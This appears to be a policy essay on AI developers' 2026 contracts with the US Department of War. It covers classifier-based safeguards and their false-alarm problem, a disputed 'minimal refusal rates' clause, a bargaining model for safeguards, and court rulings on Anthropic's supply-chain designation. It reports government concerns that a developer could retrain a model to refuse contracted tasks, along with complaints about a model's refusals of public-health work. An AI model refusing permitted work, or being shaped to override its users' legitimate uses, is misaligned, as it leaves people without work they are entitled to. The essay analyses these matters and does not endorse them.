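0.8 × 10 = 8 correct alerts, and 0.01 × 49,990 ≈ 500 false ones.

About 8 in 508 alerts, or 1.6 per cent, would then be correct. If the software blocked everything it flagged, it would stop 500 legitimate tasks a day, which no military customer would tolerate for long. If it only raised alerts, somebody would have to read about 500 classified requests a day and ask the units about the doubtful ones. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises with any classifier that looks for rare events.

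OpenAI has not said publicly who reads the alerts. If its own cleared employees read them in full and can question the unit, the company has a real but imperfect check. If the department's staff read them and tell OpenAI what they found, the verification is not independent. A clearance alone would not entitle an OpenAI employee to read the alerts.

OpenAI may also have less freedom to update the classifiers since June 2026, because NSPM-11 directs agencies to prevent material changes that the government has not approved. A new classifier that blocks requests that used to go through looks very much like a material change.

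Keeping the model in the cloud rules out some weapons, such as a drone that must keep choosing targets after the enemy jams its radio. But a model on a server could pick a target and send the choice to a drone over a working link, and simpler software on the drone could carry out the attack. OpenAI has to rely on its classifiers, its staff and the contract to guard against that design.

Dario Amodei reportedly dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". The phrase fairly describes the promise to verify, because classifiers can't establish what a request is for. But it is too harsh on the safeguards as a whole if OpenAI can really block requests, since some forbidden uses are obvious from the text and careless users will often ask plainly for what they want. Amodei was also judging a competitor that had just replaced Anthropic on classified networks, and Anthropic itself had supplied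 a model with a monitor that the company could not read.

### The disputed "minimal refusal" clause

Working together on a model also lets the customer influence it. One version of OpenAI's contract that The Intercept obtained, labelled P00003, required the company to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models". The contract defined these as models designed for national security that have "minimal refusal rates".

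OpenAI says this was a draft from the department, that it rejected the phrase, and that the final contract does not contain it. The Pentagon also denies that the phrase is in any active contract with the company. But the news site had asked only for final documents, and none of the papers it received is marked as a draft. A separate document, signed by both parties on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed then to an expanded version P00003. A government lawyer confirmed that the disputed text was the executed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and then said the correct document would follow, without giving a date. The 27 February amendment has the same heading about Mission Models, but everything under it is blacked out.

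On either account, the department asked for a model that seldom refuses. One innocent reason to want such a model is that the consumer version of ChatGPT declines to rank targets for drone strikes, so a military planner would have little use for it. Khlaaf suspects that "minimal refusal" means few or no safeguards. OpenAI says it was and still is unwilling to remove key technical safeguards to improve performance on national-security work. The correct contract might show what the parties agreed about safeguards, if the government releases that section.

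### What other developers reportedly agreed to

Other developers have different terms. The Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026) quotes Michael as saying that guardrails are "negotiable" with each company. *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026) reports that the agreements announced in May 2026 cover networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the department's labels for its classified cloud environments. A Pentagon official told the Los Angeles Times that some of the companies had active contracts while others were still waiting for theirs, so some agreements may not have had final terms yet.

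Google reportedly gave up more control over its safeguards than OpenAI says it gave up. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, citing The Information, reports that Google promised to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. The agreement allows "any lawful government purpose" and gives Google no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions. It says the system "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI thinks this wording has no legal force, because it expresses a wish without making those uses a breach of the agreement.

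Google presents the deal as something close to an ordinary sale. In *Google allows Pentagon to use its AI in classified military work*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, a spokesperson says the company provides access to its commercial models, including on Google's own infrastructure, without custom work or model development. It is unclear how adjusting the filters fits with that claim. If Google does run some of the servers, it may be technically able to see quite a lot of the military's use, while having agreed to act on very little of it.

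On the day Google signed, more than 600 of its employees sent a letter urging it to refuse all classified work. They argued that Google's representatives could not know how the military was using the technology.

Less is public about the others. xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard in February, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). A source told the Los Angeles Times that Nvidia's deal covers its Nemotron models and requires that they be used consistently with civil liberties, constitutional rights and the law. Nvidia publishes models for others to build on, so it could have such a contract and still not see how the military uses the models.

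Microsoft has long worked with the military on classified systems. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) reports that it was not immediately clear whether the new agreement changed that work much, and gives no terms specific to Microsoft. An unnamed company obtained language calling for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously. None of these reports describes a developer's right to inspect how the military uses its model.

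### Why AI companies wanted collaborative contracts

AI companies were already interested in working more closely with the department before it began to buy large language models on this scale, mostly because it was good for business. In his University of Adelaide doctoral thesis, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023), a US military lawyer, studied how business decision-makers at such companies saw the department as a customer. He surveyed firms that varied in size, maturity, location and defence experience, then interviewed some of the participants about the reasons for their views.

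The firms found the department an attractive customer despite its contracting process. They preferred contracts that were collaborative, flexible and quick to award, with room to negotiate and revise the product along the way. They liked fixed requirements and unfamiliar regulations much less. Bowne recommended that Congress broaden the department's authority to use other transaction agreements and that the department train its staff to use them.

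Bowne did his research between 2019 and 2023, so it describes past conditions. His survey asked how much firms valued contact with the people who would use their products, whether they trusted the department to use AI ethically, and how comfortable they were with lethal uses. But he wanted to know how the department could attract suppliers. A firm can want to meet its users just to build a better product, so a preference for collaboration is weak evidence that firms wanted a way to check on their customer.

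The July 2025 agreements resemble what Bowne recommended. They were prototype deals that the parties could revise as they went, and Anthropic and the department fell out while negotiating a revision.

### Participants or checks

Some critics think close collaboration makes a developer less likely to object. Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge who studies machine learning in military conflict, told The Intercept that company engineers are working "in lockstep" with the department on surveillance, targeting and killing. She thinks this casts some doubt on the limits companies claim to have set. She notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were still talking about firm red lines long after signing contracts to build "autonomous systems".

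That phrase is weaker evidence than it sounds. The agreements refer to refining models for uses that include autonomous systems, which could be drones that carry blood to field hospitals or programs that repair servers. A company could sign such a contract and still refuse to let its model choose whom to kill. Goodfriend's broader worry is harder to answer. If a company has spent a year helping to build a targeting tool and has staff at the headquarters that uses it, calling that use improper would partly mean accusing itself.

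Khlaaf objects to giving companies this role at all. She calls it worrying that private corporations have the power to make decisions in warfare that are "ultimately state obligations", including decisions about guardrails. The Pentagon also says vendors should not make such decisions but wants to make them itself, whereas Khlaaf wants the risks assessed independently. If she is right, giving developers a better view of military use would not solve the main problem.

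OpenAI says it keeps its red lines through collaboration. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, told The Intercept that its tools support legitimate national-security work while refusing uses that cross those lines. Evans also said the company would keep working closely with the department to see that it deploys them responsibly. Anthropic, Google and xAI did not comment.

In one case, taking part seems to have helped a developer object. Google entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, apparently the same effort in which participants used OpenAI's published weights. The Straits Times reports that Google's submission was among the successful ones, but that the company withdrew after an internal ethics review. Google knew what the technology was for because the contest had a stated purpose, and it could leave before anyone used its work in the field.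 However, its official explanation was a lack of "resourcing", which gave the Pentagon no ethical objection to answer.

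## How access and dependence become bargaining power

When Google left the drone-swarm contest, the Pentagon still had other entrants to choose from, and a company that has left can't set terms for those that stay. This is one argument for staying. When a developer works closely with the military, officers come to rely on its model and its staff in their daily work, which makes them hard to replace. The developer can then ask for safety assurances as a condition of continuing.

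This argument could fail at any step. The military might rely on someone other than the developer, or its reliance might not last. A military that notices how much it depends on the developer may also end that dependence rather than accept the developer's terms.

### When a department accepts a safeguard

Suppose a developer will supply its model only with a certain safeguard. Let *C* be what the safeguard costs the department, including the uses it gives up and the embarrassment of letting a supplier set terms. Let *V* be the value of this model, *A* the value of the best alternative that comes without the safeguard, and *S* the cost of switching. Accepting leaves the department with *V* − *C*, and switching leaves it with *A* − *S*. It does better by accepting if

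*C* < (*V* − *A*) + *S*

The numbers in this table are invented, in arbitrary units.

| | Only this model is on the classified network | Rivals are on the same network |
|---|---|---|
| Value of this model (*V*) | 100 | 100 |
| Value of the best alternative (*A*) | 85 | 97 |
| Cost of switching (*S*) | 10 | 2 |
| Room for a safeguard costing up to | 25 | 5 |

The developer's model is equally good in both columns, but the developer has four-fifths less bargaining room in the second because its rivals improved and got clearance for the same networks.

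The department pays the switching cost only once, but a safeguard may cost it something every year. If the model in the first column is better by 15 a year and switching costs 10, the department would accept a safeguard costing up to 25 for one year. Over five years, it would accept one costing at most 15 + 10/5 = 17 a year. Dependence therefore gives a developer more bargaining power in a crisis than in a long contract.

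A developer can also win promises more easily than ways to check them. The department gives up little by making a promise that nobody can verify, since it could break the promise unseen. If the department rates a promise not to spy on Americans as a concession of 3 points and letting the developer inspect records as one of 12, a developer with enough bargaining power to win 25 points of concessions could get both. A developer that could win only 5 points would get just the promise.

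The developer must also stand to lose more by signing without the safeguard than by leaving, or its threat to leave won't be credible. Suppose signing would do it 12 units of harm, because staff would resign and customers would object, and leaving would do it 5, in lost business. The department should then believe the threat. But if the government can raise the harm from leaving to 30 by scaring off the company's other customers, it can probably refuse the safeguard and still get the developer to sign.

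### Did collaboration make the military depend on Claude?

The military's dependence on Claude is the best-documented case, but it fits the argument awkwardly. In *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI*, Metz attributes Anthropic's lead on classified systems to its agreement to integrate its models with Palantir's technology. Anthropic tailored Claude Gov to national-security work but could not see how the military used the model, so the military came to depend on Claude through something close to an arm's-length sale.

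Part of this dependence is on the integrator rather than the model developer. An analyst who has learned Palantir's software can keep using it when Palantir replaces the underlying model. Emil Michael said that the Palantir work had moved off Claude months before September 2026, which suggests that this is roughly what happened.

Closer collaboration might make a military unit's dependence on a developer harder to end. If OpenAI's engineers write a unit's instructions to the model and fix its tools every week, a unit that stopped working with OpenAI would lose the engineers' help as well as the model. This is plausible, but nobody has published evidence of it yet.

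There is better evidence that Claude was hard to replace. In February 2026 an official admitted to Axios that the military would struggle to replace it quickly, because "the other model companies are just behind" in specialised government applications. Agencies that had built Claude more deeply into their work also took longer to withdraw it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude at once, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models within about a week. The Department of War gave itself 180 days. By Michael's count, it had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work off Claude by 10 September, slightly after that period ended.

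Replacing Claude took more than half a year, during a war, but the department completed most of the work. Contractors also bore some of the cost. Trade associations told the court that their members had to re-engineer products to keep their defence contracts. These costs add little to the developer's bargaining power unless contractors pass them on to the department or complain loudly enough to influence it.

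### The negotiations with Anthropic

In the talks about GenAI.mil, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its usage restrictions and kept only its two red lines. The court did not list the restrictions Anthropic gave up, so it is hard to say how much the concession was worth.

Anthropic doubted Claude's reliability in autonomous weapons. It also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

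Michael has since described a longer list of restrictions than the two in the court's account. On CNBC in November 2026, Freedom Bunker reports, he said that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Anthropic's concessions may never have taken effect, because the talks produced no contract, and Michael may have been describing older or more general terms. He may also have been exaggerating.

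From 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026, Michael and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language. Judge Lin described the private talks as consistently respectful. Their worst misunderstanding may have come at the start. According to Michael's declaration, Anthropic offered to allow exceptions to its red lines but wanted a phone call before each one. If he remembered correctly, Anthropic was softening an absolute ban, which is normally a concession, but the department took it as a demand to approve operations.

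Judge Lin found no evidence in the government's file that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Still, the department had a reason to dislike the offer, because an officer who needs an exception in the middle of a fight can't wait for a company to respond. A flexible rule could therefore hamper the department more than a flat ban on something it never meant to do. Exceptions agreed in advance would have hampered it less.

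Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, described the meeting to the court, and the government did not dispute her account. Hegseth said Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He also said the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it.

In the terms of the condition, Hegseth conceded that *V* was high and claimed that *A* was nearly as high. His claim about *A* was somewhat premature, since Metz reported on 7 March that Google, OpenAI and xAI were still not in use on classified systems. But alternatives only have to be available by the time the customer needs them, and OpenAI signed three days after the meeting.

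Hegseth gave Anthropic until the evening of 27 February to accept all lawful uses. He said he would otherwise designate the company a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. With compulsion, the department's best alternative to a deal would become the same model without the safeguard. If the legal fight and the ill will reduce the value of that alternative to the department by 8, the developer's bargaining room in the first column falls from 25 to 8, however far behind its rivals are.

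Amodei had already made switching easier by repeatedly offering to help the department move to another vendor if it decided that Anthropic was the wrong one. The offer made it more believable that Anthropic would walk away, but it also made Anthropic easier to replace. A company trying only to maximise its bargaining power would not have mentioned a handover, but its power would then have rested on the risk of troops losing a tool in the middle of a war.

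Supporters of the government object to that kind of power in itself. The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief on the government's side, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor's ability to withhold, alter or condition access can create an operational risk even if the vendor intends no sabotage. This is a serious objection to making the military dependent to win safeguards. It has less force against a developer that finishes its current contract and declines the next one with plenty of notice, although that developer also has less to bargain with.

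The talks continued after the punishment began. On the morning of 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic, Michael emailed Amodei about his latest draft, writing "I think we are very close here" and adding that he was running out of time. Soon afterwards, Amodei said publicly that discussions were continuing, and Michael replied on social media that there were "no active" negotiations.

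Judge Lin found the email hard to reconcile with Michael's description of Anthropic as a hostile company. The email also suggests that the two sides could still have agreed on terms that both preferred to a break, or at least that Michael thought so. The court's account doesn't show which side had changed its position, and Michael may have hoped that the designation would push Anthropic into signing.

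The department's stated plans and policies suggest that it would have given up little by accepting both restrictions, so the condition predicts a deal. There are a few possible explanations for why the two sides didn't reach one. An exception for Anthropic would have broken Hegseth's order that every AI contract allow any lawful use, and other vendors might have asked for the same. By late February newspapers were also covering the dispute, so a concession would have looked like a defeat. The department also may not have been acting as a single bargainer. Judge Lin saw two courses of action inside the government, with Michael working towards a contract while Hegseth and President Trump made a public example of the company. The simple condition can include precedent and loss of face in *C*, but it is hard to apply to a customer whose negotiator wants the deal and whose leaders want to punish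 the supplier.

### OpenAI's terms, and Altman on his competitors

Sam Altman began talks with the department on 25 February, according to Metz, and announced an agreement hours after Anthropic's deadline passed. He had also told the Pentagon that it should not designate Anthropic and that OpenAI shared Anthropic's objections to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

OpenAI was in an unusually strong position for those few days because the department was about to start removing the only leading model it had on classified networks and needed a replacement soon. OpenAI nevertheless accepted "all lawful purposes", with limits tied mostly to existing law. Tillipman reports that Altman later acknowledged the deal was "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". A company that negotiates for only a few days has little chance to learn how much the other side would have conceded.

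Public pressure then secured the additional wording of 2 March on domestic surveillance, which OpenAI had not obtained on its own. The backlash, including a boycott that helped push Claude to the top of Apple's App Store, had made it harder for OpenAI to keep the original terms. The department had just broken with one supplier, so it had reason to help OpenAI out of trouble. It also gave up little by agreeing to the wording, which covers only intentional surveillance.

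Tillipman thinks the department accepted OpenAI's way of writing the limits because it removed the risk that a vendor would disable the model during an operation. Metz reports that some people took the amendment as a sign of political motives, since the Pentagon had apparently given OpenAI what it refused Anthropic, and they may be right about the motives.

Altman hoped that better models would make up for an annoying safety stack, and he expected xAI to be more obliging. Together, these remarks nearly describe the bargaining condition. The annoyance is *C*, OpenAI's lead is *V* − *A*, and xAI supplies the compliant alternative. The department may prefer that alternative even if the model is worse. For example, if the annoyance is 10 and the burden of switching is 2, a compliant model that is worse by 7 is still the better choice.

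Altman had a reason to paint the competition as worse, because he was talking to staff who might have been unhappy about the deal. But xAI had in fact accepted the "all lawful use" standard by then. In mid-February the official who spoke to Axios had already claimed that one of Anthropic's three rivals had agreed to the department's terms and that the other two were more flexible than Anthropic. (The official had an interest in saying this, since it put pressure on Anthropic.)

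Altman also told his staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He said the Pentagon would listen to OpenAI's technical expertise but did not want its opinion on whether a military action was a good idea. Under those terms, a developer can warn that a model will misread a radar image but has no standing to object to the strike.

### Model quality after the break

A developer can have bargaining power without collaboration if its model does something no other model can. In April 2026, while it was suing the department, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The court cites news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, began using it. On 17 April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed opportunities for collaboration. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate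 national security moment" for the whole government to handle.

Parts of the government came back to Anthropic within weeks of an order to stop using its products. The California court had suspended the order by then, which made returning easier. Judge Lin's account of these dealings does not mention any concession on autonomous weapons or surveillance. A developer with a strong position on one product may be unable to use it to win terms for another, especially if the customer wants the first for defence against hackers and the second for targeting.

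### Google and Project Maven

Google's departure from Project Maven is the best-known case of a developer leaving military work. The Pentagon started Maven in 2017 to use software to identify vehicles, people and other objects in drone video, and Google supplied some of the technology. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and some resigned. That June, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. It then published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that violated international norms.

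The employees changed Google's policy for about seven years but had much less effect on the military. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and Google gave up whatever insight and influence it had as a contractor. The project grew into Palantir's Maven Smart System, the platform on which the military reportedly used Claude for targeting in Iran. Google is one of Anthropic's largest investors, so it had a financial stake in a supplier to the programme it had left.

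The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, and the row over Maven may have encouraged it to do so. But the case doesn't show what Google could have won by bargaining, because as far as is publicly known, Google never offered to stay in exchange for particular safeguards. Google was also fairly easy to replace, since many companies could build software that recognises vehicles.

Google has since returned to military work. It dropped its ban on weapons work in 2025, and Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* lists it among the companies whose products the Pentagon had agreed to use on classified systems by May 2026. This time an employees' letter did not stop the company. Management had probably noticed that other developers were ready to take the contracts, as they had after 2018. Google's withdrawal from the drone contest suggests that internal objections still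 have some influence.

### Asking for the same terms

The department would be less able to switch if every leading developer asked for the same safeguard. In the second column of the table, the best alternative was worth 97. If every company with a comparable model insisted on the safeguard, the department might have to fall back on an older open-weight model worth, say, 75. The room for a safeguard would then be 100 − 75 + 2 = 27 instead of 5. But a single company offering a model worth 95 without the safeguard would reduce it to 7, so the effect of joint action depends on how good a model the department can get from a developer that doesn't join in.

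The developers' public positions are fairly similar. OpenAI wrote that several other leading companies generally shared its red lines, and it asked the government to offer the terms of its contract to all AI companies and to try to settle with Anthropic. This was a clever way to seek a common standard without a pact between competitors that might have raised antitrust problems. But offering every company the same terms would not have stopped any of them from accepting weaker ones. It would also have set the standard at OpenAI's terms, which were weaker than Anthropic wanted. By May the department was dealing with eight companies separately, and Michael was calling their guardrails negotiable.

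OpenAI also said the department planned a working group with leaders from AI developers, cloud providers and the department's own policy and operational staff. The developers could use the group to raise the same privacy problem together. However, the department would convene it, and nothing OpenAI published indicates that the group would have a say over contracts.

Employees have found it easier to act together than their companies have. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from OpenAI and Google employees, who signed in their personal capacities. Technology trade associations also filed in support. But a company can oppose the government's treatment of Anthropic, as these briefs did, and still accept contract terms that Anthropic had refused. Staff have the most influence when they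 are hard to replace and willing to leave, as some of Google's were in 2018. Axios reported unease among Anthropic's own engineers about working with the Pentagon, which would have made it harder for Amodei to give in.

### What ties the developer to the department

A developer can also depend on its military customer. Anthropic could probably have given up its July 2025 agreement, worth at most $200 million over two years, without much trouble, but it had far more at stake in its other business. It told the California court that the full restrictions could cut its revenue from defence contractors and other department-related clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers contacted the company, worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract dropped Claude from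 its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

Anthropic made that estimate while asking a court for relief, so it had good reason to count every loss it could. The company kept growing after the break. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports an agreement on 27 October that gives federal, state and local bodies a 40 per cent discount on Claude. Anthropic says that around 500 such organisations now use Claude and that weekly users of its government version have increased about eightfold since February. Nobody has independently verified these figures. In November the company raised $81.3 billion on the stock market, according to Adevărul, while still saying that the exclusion had cost it billions in lost business.

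Anthropic has survived losing the Pentagon as a customer. But the California court blocked the broadest measures after a month, so the company's later growth doesn't show what complete exclusion would have done to it. A smaller company that sold mainly to defence contractors might not have lasted long enough to get a ruling.

Cleared staff also tie a developer to the department, though less visibly. Anthropic's hard-won facility clearance would be worth little if the company had no classified work. Employees whose job is to help military users will also tend to argue internally for keeping those users. So the engineers OpenAI places with combatant commands may make the military more dependent on OpenAI and also make OpenAI more reluctant to leave.

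The effects on developers' reputations have been mixed. OpenAI faced a boycott for signing. Anthropic gained users for refusing, but contractors grew wary of it. Now that Anthropic is a public company, its shareholders also follow what officials say. Michael called it a supply-chain risk on television the day after its shares began trading. They had already fallen from $111.50 at the opening to $97.17 at the close on the first day, and were lower again before trading began on the morning of the interview, so it would be a mistake to blame him for the slide.

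Judge Lin thought the government had made an example of Anthropic, presumably for other AI companies and defence contractors to see. If so, it may have weakened their bargaining power, whatever happened to Anthropic itself. A developer that walks away now would lose its contract, and the government might also go after the rest of its business. Its rivals are already on the same networks, so the department would lose much less by letting it go than it lost with Claude.

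## How governments push back, and what the courts have held

If a government dislikes a developer's terms, it can buy from a competitor, exclude the developer from the military's supply chain, or compel the developer to deliver. What the developer loses by refusing depends on which of these the government does. Hegseth raised all three at his meeting with Dario Amodei on 24 February 2026.

### Replacing, excluding and compelling a supplier

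The government's mildest response is to buy elsewhere, which requires no accusation. The department ends a contract, or lets it run out, and uses another model. Judge Lin ruled against the government on most other points, but wrote that nobody disputed its freedom to choose its AI vendor. The developer loses the contract and whatever it was learning from the work, but keeps its other customers.

Lining up several vendors in advance also makes a refusal less likely to achieve anything. Suppose four developers offer comparable models and each has an even chance of refusing some term. If they decide independently, all four will refuse only one time in 16. Real developers watch each other, so their decisions aren't independent, but the department still needs only one of them to accept. The drawback is that the department has to test, clear and integrate models it may hardly use.

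Exclusion as a supply-chain risk hurts more because it affects the developer's sales to other companies. A contractor that uses Claude to write software for the department has to find another tool for that work. Anthropic expected to lose "multiple billions" of dollars in 2026, and even $2 billion would be 20 times the yearly value of its contract with the department. Anthropic based this estimate on Hegseth's broadest order, which barred everyone who does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with the company and, on its face, applied even to work unrelated to their military contracts.

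The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept orders he considers necessary for national defence and to fill them before other orders. Hegseth warned that he might use it to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions. A developer given such an order could not refuse unless it won in court. It might well win, because requiring a steelworks to fill a shipyard's order first is very different from requiring an AI company to drop its contract terms, and even more different from requiring it to train a model that refuses less. Hegseth did not carry out the threat, so neither court had to decide whether the Act allows such demands.

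Judge Lin pointed out that the last two threats contradict each other, because using the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger. The threats are consistent only if the department feared that Anthropic would stop supplying Claude. A customer can depend on a supplier it distrusts, and may want to force deliveries until it finds another. Hegseth's order of 27 February roughly fitted this pattern, with up to six more months of service and exclusion afterwards. But officials justified the designation by the fear that Anthropic would tamper with Claude, and a department with that fear should not want to force Anthropic to keep supplying it.

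### The department's case

The department's best argument is that officials accountable to the public should make military decisions. Voters elect a president, who appoints a secretary of war with the Senate's consent, and both must obey the laws Congress passes. If Amodei, whom nobody elected, can decide that a lawful operation must do without a tool the military relies on, he holds some of the power that the Constitution gives to officials whom the public can remove. This argument doesn't depend on Anthropic's red lines being bad, since another developer with the same power and a large business in China might refuse to let its model help defend Taiwan.

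There is also a practical argument that refusals make a model hard to plan around. A commander can plan for a radio that fails once in a thousand times, because he knows the rate and can carry a spare. It is harder to plan for a model that declines a task because it resembles something its makers disapprove of, since nobody can list in advance every wording that will trigger a refusal. The government's lawyers repeatedly cited Claude's 2025 refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. An officer may reasonably wonder whether a model that refuses public-health work would help with a list of bridges to destroy.

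The America First Policy Institute accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But it argues that Judge Lin's ruling in San Francisco gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor the military depends on reserves control over lawful uses. Emil Michael has extended the argument to the department's suppliers. In a CNBC interview relayed by Freedom Bunker, he asked who is in the department's supply chain "besides weapons developers", and said that if those companies can't use Claude to develop weapons, Anthropic is a risk to the supply chain.

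The department used Anthropic's reported question about the Maduro raid as evidence of how the company might behave in future. Michael wrote in his March memo that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology during active military operations, and that this had worsened the company's "hostile posture". In court, the government listed the question among its reasons for no longer trusting Anthropic, alongside the usage restrictions, the company's public objections and the public-health refusals. The government reasoned that a supplier that asks about one operation might interfere with the next, and that the military shouldn't have to wait to see whether it does.

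Anthropic accepted much of the first argument. Amodei said publicly on 26 February that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Anthropic and the department disagreed over whether a seller may say in advance what it won't sell. Elected officials' authority over an operation doesn't obviously give them a right to use one company's product in it. The reliability argument is a good reason not to buy Claude for combat, but a weaker reason to forbid a contractor from using it to draft a maintenance manual. Anthropic could also use that argument to support its own position, because it thought Claude would make fatal mistakes in autonomous weapons. A commander can't rely on a tool that makes such mistakes, even if it follows orders.

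### Two laws for one exclusion

The department designated Anthropic under two laws on 3 March. The older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010, when Congress worried that counterfeit parts and malicious code would reach military systems through the global electronics industry. It defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national-security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. The newer law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition refers to "any person" instead of an adversary, and includes the risk that this person may "otherwise manipulate" a product.

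A company must also challenge designations under the two laws in different courts. Anthropic could challenge the designation under the 2010 law before an ordinary trial judge in San Francisco. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, noted in a brief supporting Anthropic that challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The foundation also argued that the 2018 law should be read narrowly, on the grounds that Congress had defined the risk in technical, operational terms and preferred reducing risks to banning suppliers outright.

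### San Francisco: retaliation

Judge Lin's ruling of 27 August first addressed Anthropic's claim that the government had retaliated against it for its speech. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government could still win by showing that it *would* have done the same anyway, not just that it could have.

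The evidence of motive came mostly from the officials themselves. Trump and Hegseth attacked Anthropic's rhetoric and ideology in their posts, and Michael's memo cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown. Hegseth announced the designation a day after Amodei's public statement, before anyone had written a risk assessment. Michael wrote a four-page one on the next working day.

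The government replied that Anthropic's refusal alone would have led to the designation. Judge Lin answered that the same restrictions had applied for two years while the department gave Anthropic security clearances and praised its work. This is not conclusive, since a customer can accept a restriction until it wants to do something it forbids. She also made the more damaging point that, by the summer, government lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever its contract allowed. If so, Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by signing, and the refusal can't have been the real reason for it.

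Judge Lin held that the 2010 law is aimed at covert acts, not at terms that a company openly insists on. The government had no evidence of a technical danger peculiar to Claude, so its case rested on distrust. She wrote that a vendor does not become a potential adversary by asking "probing questions" or by being stubborn about its contract. She described the question about the military operation, which she did not name, as a single incident in which an employee asked about a use and did nothing further.

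The department had also skipped required steps. The 2010 law requires the secretary to determine in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and to explain this to committees of Congress. Hegseth asserted that conclusion without discussing any alternative, and sent the committees six identical letters. The department's regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael did it, while he was negotiating the contract. Judge Lin also held that the Constitution entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to reply beforehand, and that a reply could easily have corrected the department's mistaken belief in a back door.

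One less intrusive measure was to stop buying Claude. The government answered that this would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. Judge Lin pointed to the ordinary rules on barred companies, which forbid contractors from giving them subcontracts worth more than $45,000. But those rules exempt commercial off-the-shelf products, and many contractors may get their AI models that way. So the government's point was probably stronger than she acknowledged, although Michael had not made it in his memo.

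Judge Lin rejected a claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers and dismissed claims against agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out his order. Otherwise she found for Anthropic, and held that it was entitled to a permanent injunction and to have the designation set aside.

### Washington: "what Anthropic does, not why"

The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the department from the start. On 8 April, a panel of Judges Henderson, Katsas and Rao refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, they weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the department obtains vital AI during a war. In their order, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), they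 also described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation. Judge Lin thought the impetus was Anthropic's speech, and this disagreement explains much of the difference between the two rulings on retaliation.

Katsas and Rao pressed Anthropic's lawyer at the 19 May hearing on whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On 25 September the panel upheld the designation by two votes to one. Katsas wrote for the majority that balancing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the majority also found "ample support" for the department's view that continuing to integrate Claude was a national-security risk.

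The majority's decision rested mostly on its reading of the words "otherwise manipulate". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes the key passage from Anthropic's petition for a rehearing, so the losing side chose the excerpt. The majority took the words to mean "arrange, operate, or control", and concluded that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On that reading, the department could act without suspecting sabotage or even ill will, because it was enough that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude and might shape the next one in a way that hindered the military.

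IT之家's *不服判决*, a Chinese news report based on Bloomberg, describes the worry more exactly, which is that a redesigned Claude might be unable to do tasks the department believed its contract allowed. This is a more realistic fear than sabotage, because the two sides might honestly disagree about what a contract permits, and the developer could settle the argument in its own favour by training the next model to refuse. The department could decline to install that model, but it would then have to keep using the old one.

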